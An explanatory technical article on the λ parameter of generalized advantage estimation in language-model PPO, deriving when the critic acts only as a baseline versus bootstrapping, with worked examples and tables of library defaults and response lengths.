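# The λ setting in language-model PPO: whether the critic bootstraps or only serves as a baseline

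## Language-model PPO, its critic and the parameter λ

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It lets a system act, scores the result and adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers at OpenAI applied it to language models two years later, and it became the standard method for training assistants on human preferences. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this history from the first summarization experiments onward.

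When PPO trains a language model, the model writes a response, a scoring procedure grades it, and the update makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in good responses more likely and those in bad responses less likely. A second model, the critic, uses an unfinished response to predict the score that the finished one will get. The parameter λ (lambda), a number between zero and one, controls how the update uses these predictions. At λ = 1 they only reduce noise in the update, while at lower values they also partly replace the score.

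### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. In text generation, the state s_t is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens generated before token t. The action a_t is the next token, chosen from a fixed vocabulary. The policy π is the language model itself, which gives a probability distribution over next tokens given the prefix. One response is one episode, running from token 1 to token T, which is normally a special end marker.

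The next state is the current prefix with the chosen token appended. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) write this as a transition with probability one. The prefix and token fully determine the next prefix, whereas a robot's next position depends on friction and contact as well as on the motor command. The only randomness in a response therefore comes from the policy's sampling.

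The main reward, R, comes at the end of the response and applies to the whole response. In training on human preferences, a reward model supplies R. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained such a model on pairs of summaries to predict the log odds that human labelers would judge one better than the other, then ran PPO on its output. In mathematics or programming, a checker can supply R, for instance one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. Many training runs also apply a small penalty at every token for drifting away from the starting model (the KL penalty). *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows the rewards for one summary, with 4.50 from the reward model at the end marker and per-token penalties everywhere else. With checkable answers, developers often shrink or drop the penalty because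 the policy has less to exploit. The formulas below omit it, so every reward before the last token is zero.

Reinforcement learning usually also has a discount factor, γ, which scales a reward down once for every step between it and the action. Language-model training mostly sets γ to one. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) justifies this by the finite horizon, since a response ends and the sum of its rewards cannot grow without limit. Lambert adds in *Lecture 3* of a course on post-training that the unit of optimization is the full completion. Discounting would also distort the goal. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 tokens away would keep less than one percent of its value, and at the first token a correct long answer would be worth less than an equally correct short one. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues point out in *High-Dimensional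 Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) that γ below one biases the update however accurate the critic is, while λ below one does so only when the critic is wrong.

### From one reward to a weight for each token

The aim of training is to raise the average final reward. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ so that this average rises fastest. Nobody can differentiate the score of a sampled text with respect to the parameters directly, but the probability of each sampled token is differentiable, and that turns out to be enough:

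∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

J is the average reward, and E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction of parameter change that makes token a_t more likely after its prefix. The weight A_t sets the size of the step, and a negative weight reverses its direction. Most of what follows is about how to choose A_t.

Setting A_t = R for every token gives the right gradient on average, but the estimate is noisy. If the model already solves a problem nine times in ten, nearly every response earns a reward of 1. The update then raises the probability of nearly every token, including those in clumsy steps that happened to do no damage, and these unwanted increases cancel only over many samples. Subtracting 0.9 from each reward reduces the noise, because the advantage becomes 0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure.

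The 0.9 is a baseline, a quantity that is subtracted from the reward and does not depend on the current token. Subtracting it does not change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by the baseline still gives zero. A baseline therefore affects only the noise in the gradient.

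A good baseline is specific to the prefix. If the response has already gone wrong, the expected reward may be 0.1, and a success from there is unusual. Subtracting the expected reward at the prefix gives the advantage, which is how much better token a_t is than the policy's average choice there. In text, the prefix plus the token is the next prefix, so the advantage is the change in expected final reward when a_t is added. According to Schulman and colleagues' 2015 paper, using the true advantage as the weight gives almost the lowest possible variance.

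These expectations are unknown, and estimating them is the critic's task. The critic V is usually a copy of the reward model or of the language model with an output layer that produces a single number for each prefix. Training minimizes the squared error

½ (V(s_t) − target)²

where the simplest target is the final reward that the response went on to receive. One response gives the same target at all of its prefixes, one or zero in the mathematics case, but over many responses the squared error is smallest when V(s_t) equals the average outcome from prefixes of that kind. Huang and colleagues compare the result to a reward model that gives a score at every token. It is an expensive addition. Lambert counts four models in memory during a PPO run: the policy, the critic, the scoring model and a frozen reference copy for the KL penalty.

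PPO differs from a plain policy gradient by limiting the size of the update. Because it takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, PPO tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the response was sampled. Once that ratio has moved more than a set margin, commonly 0.2, in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the gradient. This clipping does not change how the advantage is computed, so it does not affect what λ does.

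### The TD error and generalized advantage estimation

With a critic in hand, the obvious estimate of a token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction when the token appears. This is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) for t < T, and δ_T = R − V(s_T)

At the last token, the observed reward replaces the critic's next prediction in the TD error. Shen and colleagues derive that the expected TD error equals the advantage if the critic is perfect. In that case, the TD error would be enough to estimate the advantage. But a learned critic makes mistakes, which enter the update directly through the TD error.

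Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) also counts what happens later. It adds the TD errors of the following tokens, each with a further factor of λ:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t) δ_T

Others had published the formula before 2015, but Schulman and colleagues named it, analyzed it in a new way and demonstrated it on hard control problems. They defined it as a weighted average of estimates that use the episode's actual rewards for one step, two steps, three steps and so on, then the critic's value for the remainder. Each longer estimate gets λ times the weight of the one before. Code can compute the average in one pass backward through the episode, starting from A_T = δ_T and applying A_t = δ_t + λ A_{t+1}.

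A three-token example shows that λ can determine whether an update encourages or discourages a token. The critic's predictions at the three prefixes are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, and the response is correct, so R = 1. The TD errors are +0.2, −0.5 and +0.8. With λ = 0.95, the first token gets an advantage of about 0.45 and the second about 0.26, so the update makes both more likely. With λ = 0.5, the first token's advantage falls to 0.15 and the second's to −0.1, so the update makes the second token less likely, even though the response, reward and critic are the same. This happens because a lower λ gives more weight to the critic's prediction of 0.2 after the second token and less to the final reward.

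At λ = 0, each token's weight is just its own TD error. The observed reward directly affects only the last token's weight, and the earlier weights depend only on the critic. At λ = 1, all later TD errors are added in full, and the weight equals the reward received minus the critic's prediction at the current prefix.

Setting λ below one is meant to reduce the variance of the advantage estimate. A response's reward depends on all the tokens after t, most of which may have little to do with the choice made at t, so a single observed reward adds noise to the weight on a_t. A prediction made just after token t averages over possible continuations. Lowering λ gives later TD errors less weight, which removes some of this noise but makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in the prediction.

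### Baseline and bootstrap source

The critic can thus do two jobs. At the current prefix, V(s_t) serves as a baseline. Because it does not depend on a_t, the cancellation argument applies, and a bad prediction adds noise to the gradient but does not bias it. Predictions at later prefixes can depend on a_t, the token being evaluated, because s_{t+1} already includes it. Using such a prediction in place of the reward that was or would be observed is bootstrapping, and its errors may not cancel. For example, if a critic overrates responses that contain some confident phrase, the tokens of that phrase can be given too much credit.

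In the 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues considered bias a more serious problem than variance. More samples reduce variance but not bias, so the policy may settle at a solution that is not even a local optimum. They still preferred λ below one because, in their experiments, the critic was good enough that the reduction in variance outweighed the added bias.

A critic that serves only as a baseline can be useful even if its predictions are mediocre, but one that replaces part of the reward has to be accurate on unfinished responses, down to the differences between neighboring prefixes. PPO code for language models looks the same in both cases, so the presence of a critic does not show how it is being used. That depends on how much of a token's weight, at the settings people use, comes from the observed reward and how much from the critic's later predictions.

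### Where λ = 0.95 came from

The usual value of λ predates language-model PPO. In the 2015 experiments, Schulman and colleagues trained a cart to balance a pole and simulated robots with two or four legs to walk and to stand up. The robots received a reward every simulated hundredth of a second. For walking, the reward was forward speed plus a small constant, minus penalties for joint torque and impact forces, and an episode could last 2,000 steps. The best values of λ were between 0.92 and 0.99 for the pole and between 0.96 and 0.99 for two-legged walking. For standing up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. Setting λ to 0 introduced too much bias. Schulman and colleagues generally recommended a value between 0.9 and 0.99.

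Two years later, Schulman and colleagues used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 in all three groups of experiments in the PPO paper: standard control tasks, running humanoids and Atari games. When they compared versions of the objective, they searched over only the clipping margin and the penalty strength. So 0.95 seems more like a sensible choice from the earlier range than the result of a new search.

From there the setting passed into language modeling more or less by default. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used an existing implementation, PPO2, with γ changed to one and "default values for the other parameters". In its stylistic tasks the model wrote 24 tokens at a time. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) ran the Ziegler method with γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and sequences of 40 tokens. Huang and colleagues used the same γ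 and λ when they reproduced OpenAI's summarization work with responses of up to 53 tokens. Hugging Face's trainer code follows that reproduction, and its documentation, *PPO Trainer*, still lists γ = 1.0, λ = 0.95 and a response length of 53 as defaults. There were exceptions, such as *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which set both λ and γ to one.

Yuan and colleagues trace the habit to the same robots and games, and explain why it made sense there. Rewards accumulate during an episode and their sum varies a great deal between episodes, so reducing variance is useful. A language-model response instead receives a single score at the end. This also changes what the TD errors contain. In a control task the TD error is r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is a reward just measured, so each step adds new evidence even when λ is small. In text r_t is zero until the end, so every TD error except the last is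 a difference between two predictions. The score enters only through the last TD error, which is multiplied by the highest power of λ in the sum. Ziegler and colleagues adapted γ to the new setting but left λ unchanged.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, avoids the choice by removing the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the resulting advantage. The group's mean provides a baseline without a second trained model, but the method cannot distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a response.

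## What the critic does when λ equals one

GRPO does not use a critic. PPO at λ = 1 still trains one, but each token's weight depends on only one of the critic's predictions, the one made just before that token. Developers use this setting in large runs. *T1* (2026), which describes training an agent that works in a computer terminal, reports using PPO with γ = λ = 1 and a separate critic as large as the policy.

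### The TD errors cancel in pairs

Written out in full, the GAE sum at λ = 1 is

A_t = [V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] + [V(s_{t+2}) − V(s_{t+1})] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})] + [R − V(s_T)]

The first bracket adds V(s_{t+1}) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to every later prediction, up to V(s_T), which the last bracket subtracts. Only two terms survive:

A_t = R − V(s_t)

This is arithmetic, so it holds for each individual response and for any critic, however inaccurate. But the sum must run all the way to the reward. Stopping after k tokens would leave V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t), one of the estimates that GAE averages.

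For a four-token response, the critic might predict 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 at the four prefixes. If the response is correct, the TD errors are +0.1, −0.3, +0.5 and +0.2. They sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the first token's advantage at λ = 1. If the response is incorrect, only the last TD error changes, from +0.2 to −0.8.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction V(s_t) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
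| Advantage, λ = 1, correct (R = 1) | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Advantage, λ = 0, correct (R = 1) | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Advantage, λ = 1, incorrect (R = 0) | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Advantage, λ = 0, incorrect (R = 0) | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.8 |

At λ = 1, all four weights are positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong. At λ = 0, the first three weights are the same either way, so the update makes token two less likely even after a right answer. It also makes tokens one and three more likely even after a wrong answer, because the critic's prediction rose when they appeared.

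Implementations usually compute the critic's training target by adding V(s_t) back to the advantage. At λ = 1, the sum is the final reward, the target described earlier.

### Why a wrong critic adds no bias

The expected contribution of token t to the gradient is the average of (R − V(s_t)) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t). The earlier argument about baselines covers the critic's part of this. For a fixed prefix, V(s_t) is a constant that multiplies

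Σ_a π(a | s_t) ∇ log π(a | s_t) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s_t) = ∇ Σ_a π(a | s_t) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. So the critic's term is zero on average at every prefix, whatever the value of V(s_t). Only the reward's term remains, and the average of R over all continuations of a prefix and token is exactly the expected final reward in the policy gradient. Schulman and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the baseline can be any function of the states and actions that precede a_t, even the number of words in the prompt.

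Suppose that at the second prefix in the four-token example, the policy has only two candidate tokens. It picks the example's token with probability 0.4, and responses that continue from there succeed 30% of the time. It picks the alternative with probability 0.6, and those responses succeed 80% of the time. The expected reward at the prefix is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the critic's prediction of 0.6 is right. Averaged over many responses, the example's token gets an advantage of −0.3 and the alternative gets +0.2.

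If the critic predicts 0.9 instead, the averages become −0.6 and −0.1, and the update pushes against both tokens. But their probabilities sum to one, so they cannot both fall. The extra push of −0.3 acts on each token in proportion to how often the policy samples it, so its effects on the two tokens cancel. The expected gradient with respect to the log-odds of the example's token is −0.12 with either critic.

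The variance of that gradient does depend on the critic's prediction. With rewards of zero and one, it is about 0.106 per sample without a baseline, 0.048 with the correct prediction of 0.6, and 0.084 with a prediction of 0.9. If the critic predicted 1.5, the variance would be 0.286, nearly three times the variance without a baseline. A wrong baseline can therefore require many more samples.

The proof depends on what information the critic has. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, allow the critic extra information if it is independent of the current token, given the preceding tokens. A reference solution meets this condition, but the response's later tokens, its reward and any feedback on it do not. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) lets the baseline depend only on the prompt or on anything else that is independent of the whole response. This condition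 looks stricter because it treats the response as one action. V(s_t) depends on the response only through the tokens before t, and it multiplies only the gradient of token t.

Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages before training the critic on the same batch, because the reverse order would introduce bias. In the extreme case, where the critic fits the batch perfectly, V(s_t) would equal R at every prefix and every advantage would be zero.

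### Does the critic assign credit to single tokens?

Subtracting the advantages of two neighboring tokens at λ = 1 removes the reward and leaves

A_t − A_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

So within one response, the critic alone determines which tokens get more weight than others. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as token-level credit, and argues that if the predicted change between two tokens has the wrong sign, their relative credit is reversed. That seems hard to reconcile with a proof that the critic's predictions don't affect the expected gradient.

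The example shows how both statements are true. In the correct response, token two has an advantage of +0.4 and token three has +0.7. If the critic had predicted 0.9 rather than 0.3 at the third prefix, token three's advantage would fall to +0.1, below token two's. Token two's advantage would still be +0.4, because the prediction made after token two is not part of that token's weight. The prediction is the baseline for token three, and it averages out over the tokens the policy could have chosen third.

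At λ = 1, the credit given to token two is accurate only on average over many responses. The token lowered the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, but it gets a positive weight in this response because the answer happened to be correct. Of the responses that continue from it, 30% succeed and give it +0.4, while 70% fail and give it −0.6. The average is −0.3, which equals the change in expected reward. An accurate critic would give −0.3 from a single response at λ = 0, whereas at λ = 1 the policy needs many responses to learn it. A better critic only reduces the number of responses needed.

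An appendix to *TPPO* also derives that the λ = 1 estimate equals a token's true advantage on average when the critic is exact. But each update uses a limited number of responses, so noise matters. Wang and colleagues changed how the critic represents its predictions and trained at λ = 1. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a model with four billion parameters and from 37.5% to 45.9% for one with eight billion. The new critic also produced smaller policy gradients, as expected if it reduced noise. The runs made more than one update per batch, with clipping, so noise reduction may not account for the whole gain.

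### One baseline per prefix or one per prompt

GRPO's advantage is also a reward minus a baseline. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the λ = 1 estimate with the same baseline for every token, because the group's mean reward estimates the prompt's value before the response begins. If half the group succeeds, every token of the four-token response gets +0.5 if the answer is correct and −0.5 if not.

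A response's own reward is part of its group's mean, which breaks the rule that a baseline may not depend on the response it is applied to. In a group of K responses, subtracting the group mean from a reward gives (K − 1)/K times the result of subtracting the mean of the *other* responses' rewards. The mean of the others is a valid baseline, so including the response's own reward only shortens the step, by one eighth for a group of eight. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a larger effect, since it changes how much each prompt counts. With rewards of zero and one, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a prompt that the model solves half the time but 0.3 for one that it solves one time in ten, so the division gives the rarely solved prompt more influence.

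In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the variance of the advantage into the randomness of the continuation, which neither the critic nor the group mean can remove, and the baseline's own error. For the critic, this error is the variance of its prediction errors. For a single mean, which is the same at every prefix, it is the variance of the true expected reward across prefixes. The critic therefore gives the less noisy update when its prediction errors vary less than the true expected reward does.

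Long responses should favor an accurate critic. Once a derivation contains a fatal mistake, the expected reward is close to zero, so with an accurate critic R − V(s_t) is also close to zero for every later token. A group baseline of 0.5 gives each of those tokens a weight of −0.5, although none of them can change the result. These weights average out only over many samples. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason in *Limite 1B* for adding a critic to the last of three reinforcement-learning runs for a small mathematics model. The first two runs used group means. Larger groups would not help much. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that going from eight responses to sixteen reduces the standard error of the baseline from 0.19 to 0.13 for a prompt with even odds of success. Doubling the group size does not make the baseline any more specific to later prefixes, and it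 halves the number of different prompts if the batch size stays the same.

A critic also makes groups unnecessary. Training can use one response per prompt, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group. When all responses to a prompt succeed or all fail, group-relative advantages are zero, but training with a critic still gets a signal.

But new critics are often poor. When Pan and colleagues trained a model to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic predicted outcomes badly for about the first 150 steps, while policy gradients were large and the success rate was low and unstable. The model learned faster when they replaced the critic with the mean reward for the first 50 steps. In another game, FrozenLake, they added random noise to a trained critic's predictions. Performance fell as the noise grew, and collapsed when its standard deviation reached 10, compared with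 typical values of about 0.5. Such noise does not change the expected value of the plain λ = 1 gradient, but it can still make the updates useless.

Direct comparisons have no consistent winner. Pan and colleagues found that PPO succeeded more often than GRPO on Sokoban (31% against 16%) and FrozenLake (61% against 23%), but the two were about level on mathematics (37% against 38%). Wang and colleagues found that GRPO scored about one point higher in mathematics than PPO with an ordinary critic, at both model sizes. Venkatraman and colleagues report that an ordinary critic did better than the group mean on a mixture of short reasoning tasks, slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and clearly worse on Sudoku. The quality of the critic probably explains much of this variation, and measurements of how well critics predict from unfinished responses support that view.

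Two methods use both baselines. EVPO, from Pan and colleagues, uses the critic when the critic explains some of the variation in rewards, and the mean reward otherwise. It outperformed PPO and GRPO on all four of their tasks, scoring 60% on Sokoban and 42% on mathematics. Strictly, the proof does not cover EVPO, because the choice of baseline for a batch depends on that batch's own rewards. TETHER, from *Le Critique*, avoids this problem. Its baseline is a weighted average of the critic's prediction and the mean reward of the other responses in the group, with the weight taken from earlier batches. It did better than the critic alone on all four tasks tested, but worse than the group mean on Sudoku.

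### Where training code departs from the proof

The proof covers a single gradient step on fresh responses, with unmodified advantages. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive an error bound for a more realistic version of PPO. The term for bias from the critic contains a factor of 1 − λ, so it disappears at λ = 1. The terms for reusing a finite batch, for the policy drifting from the one that generated the responses, and for clipping remain. Several common features of PPO code therefore need to be checked separately.

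Dividing by the length of each response breaks the proof, so critic errors can bias the gradient even at λ = 1. Many implementations average the loss over a response's tokens, which multiplies each token's term by 1/T, where T is the response length. Because T can depend on the choice of a_t, V(s_t)/T is no longer constant across the candidate tokens. Suppose two candidates both lead to success half the time, the first through responses of 100 tokens and the second through responses of 1,000. If the critic correctly predicts 0.5, both have an average advantage of zero. If it predicts 0.3, both have an average advantage of 0.2, which becomes 0.002 for the first and 0.0002 for the second after division, so the update favors the first. If it predicts 0.7, the update favors the second.

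Prignano and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the batch instead. One response is a small part of that total, so the total depends less on a_t, but they acknowledge that this choice has its own length bias. The proof still holds if the divisor is a constant chosen in advance, such as the maximum length.

Normalizing advantages across the batch means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The proof then holds only approximately, because the mean includes the response's own reward, but the approximation improves with batch size. In a batch containing only the correct four-token response, the mean advantage is 0.45, and subtracting it leaves +0.05, −0.05, +0.25 and −0.25. The incorrect response gives the same four numbers, because the reward cancels and only the critic's predictions are left. In a batch of hundreds of responses, subtracting the mean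 removes only a small fraction of each response's own reward. Dividing by the standard deviation applies the same positive factor to every token, so it does not change the direction of that batch's update. However, a noisier critic increases the standard deviation, which shrinks every token's weight and affects the size of the step. Su and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis and note that it would need a separate bias term. Some experiments have removed normalization while also varying λ.

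With clipping, the baseline is guaranteed to cancel only at the first gradient step on a batch. At that step, the policy is still the one that wrote the responses, so every probability ratio is one and the proof holds. At later steps, PPO multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The baseline would still cancel if this were the only change, because the old probability times the ratio is the new probability, and the new probabilities also sum to one. But clipping removes some tokens from the sum, and which ones it removes depends on the sign of the advantage, which depends on the reward and therefore on the token. The baseline terms of the remaining tokens need not add up to zero.

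If rewards are zero or one and V(s_t) lies strictly between them, R − V(s_t) is positive after every success and negative after every failure, so critic errors cannot change which tokens clipping removes from the gradient. A critic with an unrestricted linear output, like the one in *Limite 1B*, could predict 1.1 and make the advantage of a correct response negative. The number of updates per batch also affects how much clipping matters. Prignano and colleagues averaged between 7 and 19 updates in their three runs, with a mask that, like PPO's clipping, depends on the sign of the advantage.

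If the policy and the critic share parameters, the proof still holds for the policy's part of the update, because the code treats the advantage as a fixed number and does not differentiate through V. It does not hold for the update as a whole, because the gradient of the critic's prediction error also changes the shared parameters, and so changes token probabilities in ways unrelated to raising the reward. Schulman and colleagues thought that sharing could speed up learning but left open how to do it with a guarantee of convergence. Wen and colleagues share all the parameters by using the language model itself as the critic, which is prompted to output a value between zero and one. They use separate optimizer states and learning rates for the two tasks. A separate critic, as in *T1*, avoids the issue but requires a second large model.

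### Adding a per-token KL penalty

The formula R − V(s_t) leaves out the KL penalty. With it, the reward at each token is reduced by

k_t = β log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)]

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each TD error now includes −k_t. The critic's predictions cancel as before, but the penalties do not:

A_t = R − (k_t + k_{t+1} + … + k_T) − V(s_t)

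A token's weight now includes the penalties from that token onward, but not earlier ones, which the token cannot affect. If the penalties in the correct four-token response are 0.02, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02 and the critic's predictions stay the same, the advantages fall from 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.40, 0.32, 0.63 and 0.18. The critic's target also changes, from the same number at every prefix to the final reward minus the penalties still to come.

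The baseline argument still holds, because V(s_t) depends only on the prefix. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) uses a coarser version, which subtracts the whole response's KL penalty from the reward and then applies one baseline per prompt. Each token's weight then also includes penalties from earlier tokens. These are constant for a given prefix, so they act as another baseline and add only noise. The penalty also depends directly on the policy's parameters, but that part of the derivative is proportional to the average of ∇ log π, which is zero. Some implementations put the KL penalty in a separate loss term instead of in the reward, and the advantage is still R − V(s_t).

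## How response length decides whether λ is close to one

At λ = 1, each later value prediction appears twice in the GAE sum with opposite signs and cancels. At lower values of λ, the cancellation is incomplete. V(s_{t+1}) is added with weight 1 in the first TD error and subtracted with weight λ in the second, which leaves a net weight of 1 − λ. V(s_{t+2}) is added with weight λ and subtracted with weight λ², which leaves λ(1 − λ), and so on. The reward appears only once, in the last TD error, with weight λ^(T−t).

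### Baseline, bootstrapped predictions and observed reward

Collecting these remainders gives

A_t = −V(s_t) + (1 − λ) Σ λ^(k−1) V(s_{t+k}) + λ^(T−t) R

where k runs from 1 to T − t. The first part is the baseline. The second consists of bootstrapped predictions, and the third is the observed reward. Together, the second and third parts estimate the final reward, and the advantage is this estimate minus the baseline.

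The weights on the predictions form a geometric series, (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) with T − t terms, which adds up to 1 − λ^(T−t). The observed reward has weight λ^(T−t), so the weights sum to one and the estimate is a weighted average of the predictions and the reward. We call λ^(T−t) the final-reward weight. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, get the same split from GAE's definition as a weighted average, in which the estimate that reaches the end gets all the remaining weight.

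In the four-token example, the critic predicted 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the first token's estimate gives the three later predictions weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the reward the remaining 0.125. The weighted predictions add up to 0.475. A correct answer adds 0.125, for an estimate of 0.6 and an advantage of +0.1. A wrong answer adds nothing, so the estimate stays at 0.475 and the advantage is −0.025. With the predictions fixed, changing the reward from zero to one always changes the advantage by the final-reward weight.

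A token's advantage can still reflect the outcome when the final reward has little weight, because the critic's later predictions may anticipate the outcome. But those predictions also lose weight with distance. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 until token 500 of a 1,000-token response, where the model finds the key step, and 1 from then on. The first token's advantage is 0.5 at λ = 1 and about 0.003 at λ = 0.99. If the critic is accurate, the smaller value is better, because the first token did not change the chance of success. If the first token did help and the critic missed it, λ = 0.99 removes nearly all the evidence of that.

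The weight on each per-token KL penalty also shrinks with its distance from the token whose advantage is being estimated. The next token's penalty has weight λ, while the score at the end of the response has weight λ^(T−t). In a long response, the observed part of an early token's advantage can therefore include many nearby penalties and almost none of the score they are meant to balance. The score then has to influence that advantage through the critic's value estimates.

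### How quickly the reward's weight falls

The final-reward weight depends on λ and on the number of tokens still to come:

| λ | 10 tokens from the end | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.077 | 0.006 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | ≈ 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

For λ near one, the weight λ^n at a distance of n tokens is approximately exp(−n(1 − λ)), so it depends only on the product n(1 − λ). The weight is about 0.37 when the product is 1 and about 0.05 when it is 3. The product reaches 1 at 100 tokens for λ = 0.99, at 1,000 for 0.999 and at 10,000 for 0.9999.

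λ is close to one for a whole response only if 1 − λ is small compared with 1/T, where T is the response's length in tokens. To give the reward at least 90% of the weight at the first token, λ has to be about 0.998 for a response of 53 tokens and 0.9999 for one of 1,000. By this standard, 0.95 is close to one only for responses of up to three tokens. The terminal agents that Wei and colleagues train can fill a context of 65,536 tokens, and at that length even λ = 0.9999 gives the reward a weight of about 0.001 at the first token.

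The average over a response's tokens is less extreme, because tokens near the end always keep most of the reward. The final-reward weights of all the tokens add up to at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 for λ = 0.95, however long the response is. For a 53-token summary the total is 18.7, an average of 0.35 per token. For a 1,000-token response the average is 0.02. At λ = 0.95, the critic therefore supplies about two thirds of the estimate on a short summary and 98% on a solution of ordinary length. The simulated robots received a reward at every step, so an advantage at λ = 0.95 still contained a few dozen observed rewards.

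### The settings in use

OpenAI's 2020 summarization work kept Ziegler and colleagues' γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. Its reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, and the trained models' summaries tended towards the upper end of that range. *AlpacaFarm*, which used λ = 1, reports tuning its settings for stability and fast convergence but gives no separate reason for its choice of λ.

Current open-source libraries have different defaults for λ. verl's *Config Explanation* lists λ = 1 with a maximum response length of 512 tokens, and OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* also gives λ = 1. Hugging Face's PPO trainer, now in the experimental part of the library, keeps 0.95. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* also uses 0.95, but it trains on mathematics problems with a maximum response length of 14,336 tokens. All four set γ to one, so λ alone determines the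 reward's weight.

| Setting | λ | Response length | Weight at first token | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 0.95 | 24 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's summarization work | 0.95 | 48 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 53 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| *AlpacaFarm* | 1 | any | 1 | 1 |
| verl | 1 | 512 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenRLHF | 1 | any | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA | 0.95 | 14,336 | ≈ 0 | 0.001 |

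The lengths given for the libraries are the maximums set in their configurations, and many responses are shorter. With the defaults in verl or OpenRLHF, the critic serves only as a baseline. In NVIDIA's example at full length, the reward supplies more than half of the estimate for only the last 14 tokens, roughly the sentence that states the answer. More than about 325 tokens from the end, the reward's weight is smaller than the 32-bit rounding error for a number near one, so the critic has to pass the result of the answer check back to the reasoning that produced the answer.

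NVIDIA's library also supports separate λ values for the policy and the critic, and a λ that changes with response length. Both are off by default. The length-dependent λ comes from a 2025 training method for long mathematical reasoning.

### A λ that rises with length

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic in *VAPO* to calculate that, with λ = 0.95, the TD error containing the reward has a coefficient of about 0.006 after 100 tokens, which is effectively zero. They argue that a fixed λ can't suit a batch of responses of different lengths, because it leaves too much variance in short responses and lets too much of the critic's error into long ones.

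Their remedy is to make the TD errors' coefficients, 1, λ, λ² and so on, add up to a fixed proportion of the response length L. If the series went on forever, its sum would be 1/(1 − λ). Setting this equal to αL, where α is a chosen constant, and solving for λ gives

λ_policy = 1 − 1/(αL)

At α = 0.05, the value used in VAPO, λ is 0.8 for a 100-token response, the familiar 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 tokens, and 0.998 for 10,000 tokens.

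With this rule, the final reward's weight depends on a token's relative position in the response and hardly at all on the response's length. Wei and colleagues show that when a fraction f of a long response remains, the weight is approximately exp(−f/α). For the first token, f is close to one, so the weight is close to exp(−1/α).

The average weight follows from the same series. A real response has L tokens, so the coefficients at its first token add up to (1 − λ^L)/(1 − λ), or αL(1 − λ^L). These coefficients are also the final-reward weights of all the tokens, read from the last token back to the first. Dividing by L gives their average, which for long responses is

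α(1 − exp(−1/α))

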